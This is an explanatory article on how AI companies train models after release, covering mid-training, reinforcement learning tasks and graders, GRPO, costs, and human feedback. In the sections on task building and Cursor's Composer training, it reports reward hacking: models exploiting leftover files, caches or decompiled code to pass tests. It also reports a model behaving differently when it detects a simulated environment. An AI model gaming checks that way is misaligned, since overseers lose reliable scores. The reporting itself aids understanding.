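# How new research findings are trained into AI models between releases

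## What can change in a model after its release

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. After releasing a model, a company keeps training it so that a later version can handle tasks and use discoveries that came too late for the first. What this later training can change depends on where the model's abilities are located and which stage of training produced them.

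### Weights and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of connected units loosely patterned on nerve cells. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an introduction for general readers, explains that the weights are random at first and that training adjusts them step by step until the network responds usefully to its input. The weights hold everything the model has learned. A company can save a copy of them, called a checkpoint, at any time and then test it, release it or train it further.

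Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The text ends at a date called the model's knowledge cutoff, so the weights contain nothing published later.

Mid-training repeats the same exercise on text that the company has selected. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, give three uses for it: moving the cutoff to a later date, deepening the model's knowledge of a particular field, and preparing the model for heavy training by trial and error. They report that Meta used a trillion tokens to mid-train a recent model and expect OpenAI to use five to ten times as many, though the OpenAI figure is an outsider's estimate. Some of the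 text comes from earlier models, since companies keep records of a previous version's attempts at tasks and train the next version on them.

Post-training covers the later methods that shape a model's skills and behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from a program that checks the answers or from a second model that imitates people's preferences. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how post-training grew from a single step into a long pipeline that continues after launch, as companies revise deployed models in successive versions.

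A model's weights are used to calculate every reply, but they don't change while somebody is using the model, so telling a chatbot that it did well has no effect on them. An article in Transformer gives two reasons why this is a good thing at present. Hostile users could push a model that learned from every remark towards racism, and even well-meaning users would in time make it lose much of its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds in the same article that safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that has kept learning since it passed them. Companies therefore change the weights in batches, by training a copy of the model, testing it, and replacing the old one with it.

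### Updates and new models

An update trains a model's existing weights further, while a new model, in the strict sense, starts from random numbers and goes through pretraining again. Transformer blurs this distinction by claiming that developers who want to update a model must retrain it on everything it was trained on before, plus the new material. A reader objected in the comments that continued pretraining needs no fresh start, and the research supports this objection. Hou and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models with 405 million and 10 billion weights, small by current standards, were trained on new text mixed with a small share of the old and lost almost no performance on the original material.

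According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more computing power for RL. Jordamøn (2026) gives a compatible account in *The AI Landscape*, a newsletter review, which says that GPT-5.5, released on April 23, 2026, was the first base model OpenAI had trained from scratch since GPT-4.5, and that the earlier 5.x versions had added post-training to a shared foundation. Both accounts come from commentators, not OpenAI, and the later one may simply repeat what was by then a common belief. Kourabi and Patel also write that other companies, namely Anthropic, xAI and especially Google, gained a good deal from larger pretraining runs.

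If the two accounts are right, version numbers are a poor guide to whether a model is new or an update of an older one. GPT-5 would be an update despite its new whole number, and GPT-5.5 would be a new model. A later knowledge cutoff doesn't necessarily mean a model is new either, since Kourabi and Patel attribute the refreshed cutoffs of OpenAI's models to mid-training. Even two models with different names can be the same model with different levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

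### How often new versions appear

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released models in November 2026. Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company's own list, dates Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to November 9, and CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up ahead of* dates a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to October. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technology site, lists three Gemini 4 models from Google on November 10, 12 and 18, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI on November 17.

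Averages over a longer period depend on what one counts. *A New Flagship Every Six Days on Average* (2026), by the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan, counted flagships, each company's leading models, up to September 22. Mark Sullivan's 2026 *Fast Company* article, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat carried in Arabic, split the year into halves. Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) made a broader count in July.

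| Count | Releases counted | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinzhiyuan | Flagships of Anthropic (8) and OpenAI (6) together | January 1 to September 22, 2026 | 19 days |
| Xinzhiyuan | Flagships of ten Chinese companies (at least 28) | Same period | Just over 9 days |
| Sullivan | Anthropic's flagships | First half of 2026, then second half to September | 46 days, then 26 |
| Sullivan | OpenAI's flagships | First half of 2026, then second half to September | 46 days, then 51 |
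| Segreto | Anthropic's releases | 2024, 2025, first half of 2026 | 116 days, 55, 29 |
| Segreto | Releases across the industry | 2024, 2025, first half of 2026 | 29 days, 14, 8 |

The average gap between Anthropic's releases in the first half of 2026 was 46 days by one count and 29 by another. Such averages are also based on few releases. A 46-day gap over half a year means about four releases, and a fifth would have cut the gap to about 36 days. Segreto himself attributes most of the industry-wide acceleration to more companies entering the field.

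These intervals do not measure progress. From April 2026, Anthropic released new Opus models on April 16, May 28, July 24 and September 22, at gaps of 42, 57 and 60 days, so the Opus line slowed slightly while the company's overall pace nearly doubled. Sullivan found that the time between wholly new flagships hardly changed during 2026 at either company. Many of the other releases are cheaper or more specialised versions of existing work. Claude Sonnet 5 came out a month after Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes its performance as close to that model's, at a lower price. Such releases benefit customers but do not raise the best available performance. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that companies also time their releases for commercial reasons, to hold market share, win business customers and shape what investors expect.

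Tests of what the models can do are a better gauge, and they give some evidence of a real speed-up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic with extensive access to the company. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The essay also relays the objections that Anthropic redacted much of the data from the public report and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster, which might account for the gain.

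### Four kinds of recent progress

"Recent progress" can mean a new fact, a new skill, better judgement or a better way of training models, and the same kind of training does not suit all four. To illustrate the differences, suppose that two mathematicians publish a faster numerical method for solving large systems of linear equations, which engineers solve to find the stresses in a bridge, a month after a model's release. The method takes a third as long as the standard routine when most of the coefficients are zero. It is no faster on small systems, and it loses accuracy when some of the equations nearly repeat one another.

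The facts to teach the model are this method's existence, its name, its authors and the conditions under which it works. These facts appear in the paper and in what other people write about it, so mid-training on those texts is the right kind of training.

The skill is to write a program that applies the method correctly to equations that are new to the model. A model may describe an algorithm accurately and still write faulty code for it. Worked solutions, supplied in mid-training or supervised fine-tuning, teach the model the basics. It can then practise through RL, because a computer can run the program, check the solution and time it. Companies have taught other skills this way. Kourabi and Patel trace the improvements that companies advertise in making slides and spreadsheets directly to additional RL.

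Judgement means recommending the method only where it fits. An engineer with fifty equations should stay with the standard routine, and so should one whose equations nearly repeat one another. A program can also score part of this by running both methods and comparing them. But if the equations suit the new method and the engineer is about to certify a bridge, someone has to decide whether a threefold gain in speed justifies relying on a month-old technique supported by only one paper. Competent people will disagree about that, and a timing test can't settle it. Companies use human feedback for such questions, including feedback from specialists. Kourabi and Patel describe doctors, lawyers and finance professionals who design tasks for models and write the criteria for grading them.

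A better training method enters differently, through the company's training software. When a model practises long tasks, a few attempts run well after the others have finished, leaving expensive chips idle. Piché and colleagues (2025), whose work Kourabi and Patel report, loaded newer weights while the slow attempts were still running, which can double the number of training rounds in the same time. A model trained with such a method may be better for it and yet contain no information about it. A company could use the invented numerical method in the same way if its own software had such equations to solve.

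### What needs no training

Some new knowledge can stay outside a model's weights, and even the newest models depend on this. According to TecAdmin, Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June, so at release its weights would not have included a method published in July.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the passages it finds to the model's context window, along with the user's question. The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, enough for the mathematicians' paper, their code and much more. A model can even pick up something of a skill from text in its window, as OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020. But the effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the window.

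Memory files last from one chat to the next. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting notes from earlier chats in a separate database, according to Transformer. Hou and colleagues group such memory with libraries of reusable skills and rules of behaviour, which are also part of the software around the model. They distinguish these lasting additions from extra computation on a single question, which usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards. An engineering firm that solved such equations every day could store a summary of the paper, a tested program and a rule on when to use it, which would give it most of what it needed without changing the model's weights.

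Retrieval works less well when neither the user nor the model knows what to search for. A user who asks why a simulation is slow will not mention a method they have never heard of, and a model that has not learned about the method may not search for it either. Retrieved text also takes up time and space each time it is used, and a description of a difficult skill is a weak substitute for practice. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise that involves some training. It adds a small set of new weights to the model and trains only those. Google offers it to customers who want to adapt Gemini. Transformer compares the added weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change the recipes but would hardly turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

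## Turning a finding into tasks with an automatic score

If stored notes and retrieved text do not give good enough results, a company can have the model practise the new method until it applies it reliably. The usual form of practice is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which each attempt is checked by a program or against a known answer. This requires many tasks, each with a written instruction (the prompt) and a grader, which is the test, program or model that scores the attempt. The model works in an environment, a simulated setting with the files and tools for the job.

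For a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 unnamed people about this work, from AI companies and the startups that sell environments to them. An employee of one startup estimated that customers ask for RL tasks ten to twenty times as often as for benchmarks, the fixed tests on which companies compare models. Companies also save attempts at the tasks and train later versions on them, which requires only one good attempt per task. A founder said that companies trailing the leaders are more interested in this use because large-scale RL is hard to get working.

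### Building one task

The first step is to choose a skill that a program can check, here writing code that applies the invented numerical method quickly and correctly. The next step is to write a prompt, which could ask for a program that solves the 200,000 equations in a given file, to a stated accuracy, in under 30 seconds on one processor core. If the standard routine takes 60 seconds on these equations and the new method takes 20, the limit rules out the standard routine but leaves some slack for an imperfect program that uses the new method. The prompt has to state everything the grader will check, or a good program may fail on a condition the model couldn't have known about.

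The environment for this task is a container, a sealed package of software that holds an operating system, a compiler, the standard routine and the file of equations. Every attempt starts from an identical copy. The builder has to decide whether to include the mathematicians' paper. If it is included, the model practises turning a description into code; otherwise, the model has to rely on what it learned in mid-training. The builder cuts off internet access in either case, because a finished program might already be available online.

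The grader runs the submitted program on equations the model has not seen, substitutes the results back into them to measure the remaining error, and times the run. A program that is both accurate and fast enough scores 1, and any other program scores 0. A grader can also give partial credit. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes a long training effort on about 136,000 tasks, a program's score was the fraction of tests it passed, or zero if it failed to compile or took more than five seconds in total. NVIDIA ran these programs on separate servers so that a faulty one could not damage the training run.

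The builder has to test the grader before anyone uses the task. Kourabi and Patel describe how this works in SWE-rebench, an automated collection of programming tasks based on changes that programmers have made to public code. A task counts as valid only if at least one test fails before the programmer's fix, every failing test passes after it, and everything that worked before still works. Of 450,000 proposed changes, 21,336 (less than 5 per cent) passed this check and the earlier filters. By the same rule, the numerical task is valid only if a correct program for the new method passes and the standard routine fails.

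A specialist who has not seen the reference program then tries to solve the task from the prompt alone. If the specialist fails, the instruction may be ambiguous or the grader may be wrong. This check matters most for tasks the model never solves. A founder told Barber and Denain that such a task may be impossible unless another person has solved it from the prompt alone.

The builder also has to look for cheats by reading the model's attempts. A program could meet the 30-second limit by running the standard routine on sixteen cores instead of one. It could also read the correct answers from a file the grader left behind, or alter the clock. The interviewees' most consistent worry was this kind of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. One described a model that fixed a bug by looking up later versions of the code, which the builder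 had forgotten to remove from the project's history. A founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust.

The set of tasks should include some where the new method is the wrong choice, because otherwise training will reward the model for using it everywhere. These tasks should contain small systems, or equations that nearly repeat one another, so that only the standard routine passes. Human feedback is still needed to decide whether an engineer should rely on the method to certify a bridge.

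### How scores change the weights

A widely used procedure for the training itself is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the procedure compares each score with the others in the group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, mean(r) is the group's average score, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the average.

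Suppose the model writes eight programs for the numerical task and two of them pass. The mean score is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each successful program has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make programs like the two successes more likely and programs like the six failures less likely.

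A success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If only one program in eight had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, and a single success among 64 attempts gets about +7.9. But if all eight programs fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, as a result, this kind of training teaches a model least from problems just beyond its reach. Partial credit helps because one failed program may pass more tests than another.

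GRPO also limits how far one round of training can move the model. It adjusts the weights to maximise the average, over all attempts, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)Aᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the probability of the attempt under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip function keeps this ratio between the two bounds. In *Scaling Up RL* the bounds were 0.8 and 1.4, so once a successful attempt had become 40 per cent more likely, making it likelier still earned nothing more in that round. NVIDIA's researchers also subtracted a small penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model.

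Even with these limits, a long run needs supervision. NVIDIA's went through at least eight stages. In the third, the model's answers suddenly grew longer because it repeated itself and failed to stop, so the researchers began to penalise answers that did not end properly. They also had to keep the model's attempts varied. If a model settles early on one way of solving a problem, its attempts are nearly alike, and comparing them within the group provides little information. To prevent this, the researchers made the model's choice of words more random and periodically replaced the earlier copy of the model used in the drift penalty with a more recent one.

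### How hard a task should be

The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and it determines how likely a group of attempts is to contain anything to learn from. With a pass rate of p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, that chance is about 15 per cent for 8 attempts, 73 per cent for 64 and 92 per cent for 128.

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to pass each task at least 2 to 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. Builders still include some tasks that the model always fails, because it may become able to solve them after learning from easier ones. This only works if the tasks share skills. If they are unrelated puzzles, learning the easy ones may not help the model solve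 the hard ones, even when the pass rates are right.

The difficulty of the numerical task is easy to adjust. If none of 128 programs passes, the builder can raise the time limit to 45 seconds, reduce the number of equations or put the paper in the container, and if most pass, the builder can do the opposite. A task based on somebody else's software bug offers fewer adjustments, so a company has to collect many such tasks and discard those that are too easy or too hard.

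### What a thousand tasks cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Particularly complex software tasks rarely cost as much as $20,000. The environment may cost extra. Kourabi and Patel put a copy of a website at about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as shared use. These prices date from around the beginning of 2026.

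Training on the tasks costs money too. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated $2,400 of computing per task. They assumed 64 attempts at each task per training run, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per run, and they expected a company to use each task in five runs.

The $2,400 was a forecast for the following year when Erdil and colleagues published it in August 2025, but Barber and Denain quote it as what companies spend. At the time, Erdil and colleagues were seeing about 100,000 tokens per attempt, which gives $480 over the five runs. The $15 was the retail price of using xAI's model Grok 4, so it measures the revenue a company gives up by not selling the computing power, which may be well above what the company pays for that power. Erdil and colleagues also work for Mechanize, which sells elaborate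 tasks and benefits if customers believe that cheap ones are wasteful.

The cost depends heavily on the length of each attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a length of about 12,000 tokens per attempt for the first version of DeepSeek-R1 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table uses the same price and 320 attempts for each length.

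| Cost | Per task | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the tasks | $200 to $2,000 | $200,000 to $2 million |
| Computing, 12,000 tokens per attempt | $58 | $58,000 |
| Computing, 100,000 tokens per attempt | $480 | $480,000 |
| Computing, 500,000 tokens per attempt | $2,400 | $2.4 million |

A thousand tasks on the numerical method, at $1,000 each and 100,000 tokens per attempt, would therefore cost about $1.5 million. A company might well pay less, because once the first few tasks work, a program can generate new systems of equations almost for free. The company would be unlikely to spend even that much on one modest finding unless the tasks also trained a wider skill, such as choosing and programming numerical methods.

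Total spending is much larger. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computing in 2026. Erdil and colleagues cite this kind of imbalance to argue that companies should pay for better tasks, since a poor task wastes the computing used on it. They predicted that tasks would cost a few thousand dollars each within about a year. The interviewees' figures, from a few months later, were mostly lower.

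### Generating tasks from working code

Erdil and colleagues also expected companies to move away from synthetic tasks, which software generates in bulk. But Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Composer 2.5 is an update in the strict sense, because it and Composer 2 both start from the same openly available checkpoint, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. During training, Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its tasks, so Cursor had to select and create progressively harder ones.

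In one method, Cursor gives an AI agent, a model that can use tools and edit files, a working program with a large set of tests. The agent removes the code for a particular feature and leaves the rest working. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and is rewarded if the original tests pass. This makes tasks easier to build because the deleted code proves that a solution exists, the tests are already written, and each program can supply many tasks.

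The deletions were sometimes incomplete. In one case the model found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct the interface of an outside software library. This might deserve praise on a real job, but it defeats the purpose of the training because the model is rewarded for finding traces that wouldn't exist if the feature had never been written.

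Cursor found both cases by using AI agents as monitoring tools. The company doesn't say how many such cases there were, so it's hard to judge how much they affected the result. They do count against a claim in *Scaling Up RL* that automatic checks avoid the reward hacking that learned models of human preference are prone to. The tests in Cursor's tasks were accurate, and the model still passed them without doing the intended work.

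Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it then behaves differently and tries tricks that might raise its score. He therefore wants the simulation to resemble real use as closely as possible. Removing leftover files would not be enough, since a model could still learn to work one way in training and another way for customers.

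Long tasks pose a different problem because an attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and end with one score. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then takes hundreds of correct steps, the final score will hardly reflect the mistake. Cursor added a training method that inserts a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next words. Cursor then trains the model to produce those improved probabilities without the hint. This corrects the particular mistake, while Cursor still uses the final score to train the model on the attempt as a whole.

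### Fields in which nobody can replay the task

Thousands of copies of the numerical task can run at once, and each gives a result within a minute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that this speed and scale matter as much as the automatic score. He gives the example of computer use, where a model operates websites and programs as a person would. Success is usually easy to check, for instance by looking at whether an item is in the shopping basket. Even so, he writes, models have improved more slowly at computer use than at programming and mathematics.

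Dwarkesh Patel attributes the delay in computer use partly to the lack of a replayable setting. On this argument, models need many attempts because they learn little from each one. A thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Patel concedes that computer use has other handicaps, since models see little good visual material in pretraining and video quickly fills the context window. His example therefore can't show how much of the delay comes from the lack of replay.

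He also accepts the objection that companies can build copies of the websites, which they already do. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At $20,000 each, these would cost between $2 million and $20 million, a small sum next to its computing budget. Quality is a greater obstacle than price. A researcher at an AI company complained to Barber and Denain that many builders have a model hastily produce a faulty website that is useless for training. Dwarkesh Patel expects computer use to improve quickly if models become good enough at programming to build accurate copies.

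His argument is stronger for fields that software can't simulate. A company can't rerun an election a thousand times with one speech changed, and it may wait years to find out whether a business plan worked. Even then, it couldn't tell from a single outcome which decision mattered.

AI companies are betting that practice on enough replayable tasks will produce general skills, such as planning and recovering from errors, that carry over to these fields. The evidence for such transfer is mixed at best. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks do not transfer well to other abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search for information and then tested it on 100 mathematics problems. It could solve 84 of them both before and after the training. But they used only 200 training problems, and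 a company that trains on hundreds of thousands of varied tasks might get a different result. Dwarkesh Patel's own evidence is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short texts may do worse on long ones, and Patel admits that he may be reading too much into it.

Models can also practise some of the work in fields such as law. A model can write legal briefs as often as the company likes, with each one scored against a lawyer's written criteria. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples doesn't require the task to be replayed. With either method, the model learns what experts consider good work, which may differ from what wins the case. Dwarkesh Patel would prefer models to learn from what happens when people use them.

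### Whether practice adds new abilities

Even a perfect task may teach less than it appears to. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether models trained by RLVR can solve problems they could not solve before, or only solve the same ones more often. To tell these apart, they used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all within 256 attempts.

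On a set of difficult mathematics problems, RLVR raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. The pattern was much the same in programming and in problems with pictures. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the original model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's rare correct answers to the hardest questions and found that, for most of those questions, at least one correct answer rested on valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the results.

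Their explanation is that the model can learn only from attempts it makes. Its earlier training determines which attempts are likely, and attempts that depart far from that training are usually nonsense and get no reward. RLVR therefore reinforces the better attempts the model already makes, and may lose some rare solutions. A model that had never read about the new numerical method would almost certainly not reinvent it in 64 attempts, so there would be no success to reinforce.

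Researchers at NVIDIA have argued that longer and broader training can do more. In *Scaling Up RL*, they report gains of 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Both gains are in pass@1, however, and Yue and colleagues never disputed that RLVR raises pass@1.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *BroRL*, using a model of the same size that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with 16 attempts per task. Further training with 16 attempts made it worse at mathematics, while raising the number to 512 brought further gains. This may be because a solution that the model finds once in a thousand attempts appears in only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16, but in 40 per cent of groups of 512. Yue and colleagues had found weaker evidence of this effect when an increase from 8 to 32 attempts improved pass@128,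 although the original model still scored higher.

Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for larger groups. Each update makes the correct choices that the model tried more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Correct choices that it did not try may become less likely as a side effect, and larger groups leave fewer of these. The proof covers a single training step under simplified conditions. It gives a good reason to think that small groups cause some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed, but it does not show that a model can discover a solution whose probability is practically zero. A group of 512 attempts also uses 32 times as many tokens per task as a group of 16.

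Tasks with tools may be different, as Yue and colleagues suggested. Zhai and colleagues tested questions that require two searches in sequence, such as the nationality of a film's director, where the model must first find the director's name. With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching in each attempt, the original model could answer 77 of 100 questions and the model trained by RL could answer 81. The trained model could answer five questions that the original could not, but lost the ability to answer one. Zhai and colleagues treat this as proof that RL extends what agents can do, but six changed questions are too few to prove that. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. On the mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the same model gained three and lost three.

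Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. A third model, fine-tuned to reproduce example searches for the same 200 training problems, could answer only 73 of the questions. The model trained by RL answered nine that the fine-tuned model could not, and missed one that the fine-tuned model answered. RL seems to have preserved more of the original ability than fine-tuning did. Zhai and colleagues' analysis also fits the view of Yue and colleagues better than their headline suggests, since they conclude that RL gave more weight to strategies the model already had. The model improved mainly in how it used the information it found, and much less in what it searched for.

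Cai and colleagues combined RL with a small amount of teaching. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then chose ten problems just inside that limit and ten just outside it, and trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them before moving on to RL. After three rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics tests, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR.

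That second average combines very different results. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 by about 14 points and lowered Llama 3.1's by about 15, which is hard to square with a general rule that RLVR never expands the range of problems a model can solve, or that it always does. The combined method, which adds material from outside the model, produced larger and steadier gains. This is consistent with another finding by Yue and colleagues, that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger one.

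The dispute also matters less to users than to researchers. Most people ask a question only once, so a model that answers correctly in one attempt out of three is far more useful to them than one that does so in one out of a hundred. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, while Composer 2.5 has about a trillion, and larger models may start with more ability for practice to improve. But even a large model may have no ability to build on when a finding was published after its release, so it should be trained on the paper and some worked programs before it practices.

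## Training on human feedback

An engineer who is about to certify a bridge may ask a model which routine to use. Automatic scores don't determine what the model should answer, or how strongly it should word any doubts about the new method. It could say that the new method is three times as fast. It could also say that the method was three times as fast in the only published tests, and that the engineer should check the result against the standard routine. Both replies are true, but most specialists would probably prefer the second. To train a model towards that reply, a company has to turn the specialists' preference into a score.

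### Learning a score from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets this score from a second model. OpenAI described the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People compared two answers to the same prompt and marked the better one. OpenAI used their choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. It then used RL to train the language model to write answers that score higher. People had to judge only a sample of the answers because the reward model could score the rest.

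Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores mean each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A score difference of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88 per cent. Only differences count, so a score of 5 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

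To fit the reward model, the training program adjusts the model's weights so that the choices people made become more probable. An unexpected choice has more effect than an expected one. If two answers' scores differ by 1 and the rater picks the lower-scoring answer, the adjustment to the scores is 2.7 times as large as when the rater picks the higher-scoring one. If 73 out of 100 engineers prefer the careful reply about the bridge, the scores settle at a difference of about 1.

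The company then trains the language model to raise its score without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this training, which real procedures only approximate:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how strongly training favours replies with higher reward. Suppose that before training the model gave the careful reply and the bare one equally often. With β at 1, it would give the careful reply 73 per cent of the time after training, matching the share of engineers who preferred it. With β at 3, it would give that reply 95 per cent of the time. Strong training can therefore make the model give the majority's preferred reply almost every time, which is a drawback if the other 27 engineers had good reasons for their choice.

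### Why a reward model goes stale

Developers fit a reward model to answers that people have compared. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like these, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. For example, raters may have preferred replies with one warning to replies with none. The reward model could then give even higher scores to replies with ten warnings, although no rater has seen such replies and the extra warnings make them worse.

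*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this problem can remain even with unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers. A reward model only approximates people's preferences, and the best approximation for the old answers is generally not the best one for the new answers. Also, if all the comparisons date from before the mathematicians' paper, none of them includes a reply that recommends the method, and people may have preferred the standard routine every time.

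The usual remedy is to have people compare answers from the current model. In the Google DeepMind study *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested several schedules for collecting comparisons and training on them, using a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. In the simplest schedule, they collected every comparison on answers from the starting model, fitted the reward model once and then trained the language model. In a periodic schedule, they gathered new answers after every 25,600 comparisons and retrained both models from their starting points. In an online schedule, they updated both models after every 64 comparisons.

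The best method also chose which answers to compare. It wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, scored them with 100 slightly different versions of the reward model's final layers, and asked for a comparison of the pair on which those versions disagreed most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the reward model could learn from a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" but would have learned almost nothing from one between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". The method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the result that the simplest schedule reached with 200,000.

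The experiment used a simulated rater instead of people. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, chose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula and also judged the final results. The study is good evidence that fresh, well-chosen comparisons are more useful, but the tenfold saving may not hold with real raters, who get tired and contradict themselves in ways the formula does not describe. The thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues project for a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

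Other researchers adjust the reward model during training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that adapting it to the current model's answers made training faster and improved results on a separate test. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general move from fixed reward models towards updating the reward model and language model together, and proposes a way for the reward model to improve itself using the language model's latest answers. This may keep the scores usable for longer, but it can't show what engineers think of a numerical method that none of them has been asked about.

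### Rubrics and principles

A comparison records which answer raters preferred but not why. If they prefer the careful reply about the bridge, the reason could be the warning, the length or the tidy layout. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. The paper proposes using a rubric instead, which is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. An AI grader checks each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the weight of all the criteria. An automatic test is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

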